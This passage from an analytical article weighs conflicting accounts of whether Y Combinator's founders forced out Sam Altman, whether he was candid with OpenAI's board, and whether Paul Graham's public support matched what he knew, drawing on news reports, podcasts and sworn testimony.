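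Altman told some partners that he would give up the presidency and become chairman. When YC announced a new president in May 2019, it wrote that "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC". A few months later YC changed this to say that he had "stepped away from any formal position", and it later deleted the line. A filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission still listed him as chairman in 2021. Altman says he did not learn of this until much later.

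These edits are useful evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory. They show that the terms of Altman's exit changed after YC announced them, and Graham did not explain why in his short statement. It is unclear from the edits whether Altman had claimed a post nobody had agreed to give him, or whether he and YC had agreed on it and then changed their minds.

| | Washington Post (2023) | Graham (2023–2026) | New Yorker (2026) |
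|---|---|---|---|
| Who confronted Altman | Graham, who flew in from Britain | Graham and Livingston, mainly Livingston | Graham and Livingston |
| Why | He put his own interests first | He could not do both jobs | Partners did not trust him |
| Could he have stayed? | No | Yes, by giving up OpenAI | No, according to what Graham said privately |
| How he reacted | Not known | He agreed | He agreed, then resisted |

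In all three versions, YC's founders started the conversation, and Altman did not simply decide to leave. Graham did not mention a flight in his 2024 statement, but he could just as easily have flown over to give Altman an ultimatum as to fire him.

The accounts are hardest to reconcile on when Graham heard from the partners. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the partners went to him in 2018, before the frank conversation. Graham replied on X, denying that he and Livingston had "removed" Altman because partners distrusted him, and recalled a partner telling him about the discontent after Altman had resigned. If partners did complain before the conversation, it is hard to believe that their complaints played no part in Altman's departure.

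### Does "choose one" mean "fired"?

Whether Altman was fired depends on what would have happened if he had chosen YC. Graham has consistently said that YC would have kept him. In March 2026 he appeared on The Social Radars, the podcast that Livingston hosts with Carolynn Levy, a longtime YC colleague. In the episode, *Paul Graham, Founder, Y Combinator* (2026), the three treated the firing as a myth and said that if Altman had handed OpenAI to somebody else, "We would have taken that deal." If so, YC did not fire Altman by making him choose between two full-time jobs. But if the partners already wanted him gone, the offer to let him stay was a courtesy, and "fired" is a fair word for it. By Graham's own account, he and Livingston gave Altman the choice when OpenAI had just named him chief executive, so they could probably guess what he would say.

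Graham also told the New Yorker that "We didn't have the legal power to fire anyone" and that they could only apply "moral pressure". His 2010 essay describes investors in the same position when founders control the board, able to persuade but not compel. Graham's lack of legal power doesn't settle whether he pushed Altman out, though, because the pressure was enough at YC. OpenAI's directors did have the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't make his removal last.

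On the present evidence, YC's founders made Altman choose between YC and OpenAI, and he chose OpenAI. No one has established that he was fired, but saying he "left to work on OpenAI" omits the ultimatum.

### Was Altman candid with OpenAI's board?

Toner's examples vary considerably in strength. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman replied that OpenAI had expected a low-key research release, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. Hardly anyone at OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be, so how the directors learned of the launch is weak evidence that he was hiding something.

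Toner also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name temporarily because that was quickest, and that he had no financial interest in it. Even so, directors who had to judge his independence needed to know. Toner's most serious charge was that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, but she gave no details.

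The most specific allegation concerns Altman's attempt to remove Toner from the board in October 2023, after she published a paper that he thought had harmed the company. According to the New York Times, whose sources were anonymous, he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner gone. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false".

Sutskever's deposition makes the story easier to believe. He testified that he thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he had at one point supported removing Toner. With Sutskever and Brockman behind him, Altman needed only one more vote, and saying that McCauley agreed would have suggested he had it. That gives Altman a motive to say it but doesn't prove that he did. Altman has said that he "very significantly" disagrees with Toner's recollection of events. But when Livingston and Levy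 interviewed him for The Social Radars in December 2024, he conceded that he had tried to get a director off the board "in a way that I think I didn't handle well".

Two books published in 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, also covered the dismissal. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, describes the excerpt as an account drawn from insiders, with accusations and shifting alliances among OpenAI's leaders.

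Sutskever's testimony carries more weight than an anonymous account because he gave it under his own name and under oath. He confirmed that in his memo he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he had thought dismissal was the right response. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected him to make the board's discussions "disappear".

The questioning also showed that much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. In one section Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had not learned any facts that changed his view. The memo is therefore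 best read as Murati's evidence, endorsed by Sutskever, rather than as two independent cases against Altman.

Murati's position has been unclear. After the crisis, her lawyer denied that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported the decision. But according to Tech Brew, Musk's lawyer cited her and McCauley in May 2026 among the insiders who had described Altman as untruthful in testimony.

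Toner testified at the same trial. Fortune (2026) reported that she attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, not to a single cause. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Altman answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was trustworthy. Altman also said he was sure he had not always told the truth in his life, which almost anyone would have to admit.

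Some of the criticism comes from people who took no part in the board's vote. Geoffrey Irving, who worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote that Altman was always nice to him but had lied to him "on various occasions" and treated others worse. The New Yorker obtained memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei's claims call for some caution because he now runs a competitor, but Irving's complaint is unrelated to the board's quarrel.

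In Altman's favor, the directors who received the law firm's findings in 2024 kept him on, and the public has seen few of the documents his critics rely on. It still seems likely that he was not consistently candid with the board. Several people who worked closely with him made similar complaints, some under oath, and the story about McCauley is specific enough that she could contradict it. It is much less certain how serious his conduct was, because the worst charge, about safety processes, is also the vaguest.

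### Was he candid at YC?

The evidence here is thinner and rests mostly on one remark. Farrow and Marantz reported that Graham once told YC colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Graham remembers a milder remark. He says that after Altman resigned, a partner told him that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran YC. Graham says he replied that Altman had assured him and Livingston of the opposite, so Altman must have been "either out of touch or lying to us".

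These could be two memories of the same conversation, since a listener might easily remember "lying" and forget "out of touch". Graham also offered an innocent explanation. He said YC's presidents tend to report that the partners are happy because saying otherwise means admitting they are doing a bad job. He added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake.

Even in Graham's version, Altman told YC's founders something untrue about how well he was doing his job. It is unclear whether he knew it was untrue. The founders had relied on him to report on his own performance as president, and OpenAI's directors later did the same. Graham said YC's founders have since learned to ask the partners directly.

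The dispute over the chairmanship might be more informative if anyone could establish what the partners had agreed to. The passage in Sutskever's memo does not help, because he got it third-hand and never checked it.

### Did Graham's public support match what he knew?

The evidence available in 2014, when Graham called Altman "fundamentally benevolent", probably supported his confidence. Two stories about Altman's earlier years have since come out. In December 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that senior employees at Loopt had twice urged its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". The New Yorker reported that Aaron Swartz, a programmer in the same first YC batch who died in 2013, had warned friends that Altman could "never be trusted". Both accounts became public a decade or more after the events, and there is no evidence that Graham had heard either when he handed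 over YC.

By November 2023 Graham knew more than he had at the time of the resignation. If his own account is right, he had since discovered that Altman had misinformed him about the partners. He also knew that Altman had not given YC enough attention. In the 2026 podcast the three speakers described YC in those years as "a little bit neglected", and one compared it to a barefoot child "that didn't get very much love".

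Graham is not known to have mentioned any of this during the crisis. His remark about board control did not vouch for Altman's honesty, so it wasn't misleading in itself. But people who took it as support for Altman could not have known that Graham had himself received bad information from him. If the New Yorker's version is accurate, Graham's private and public statements differed much more, and his later denials are misleading too.

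Graham's recent statements have been narrow. In April 2026 he wrote, "It's not because I want to defend Sam that I keep insisting on this", and explained that false accounts of his own actions annoyed him. Daring Fireball pointed out that Graham was answering an article about whether Altman can be trusted, and never said that Altman can. This omission doesn't prove that Graham has doubts, because a person can correct a factual error without vouching for someone's character, though Graham had been willing to vouch for Altman's in 2014.

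The podcast speakers did offer one argument for Altman's good faith. Some people suspect that he used the nonprofit as a trick, but the speakers said he was such a good fundraiser that he could have started an ordinary company and saved himself years of trouble. This fits Altman's recollection in the 2024 interview that raising money for the nonprofit had been "shockingly hard". The argument is fairly persuasive about his motives in 2015, but it has no bearing on what he told the directors in 2023.

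Graham's confidence in Altman's ability has held up much better than his judgement of Altman's character. He said on the podcast that he had chosen Altman in 2014 because "Sam gets whatever he wants in life", so YC could not fail if Altman's own success depended on it. He said his mistake was not making Altman promise to work on nothing else.
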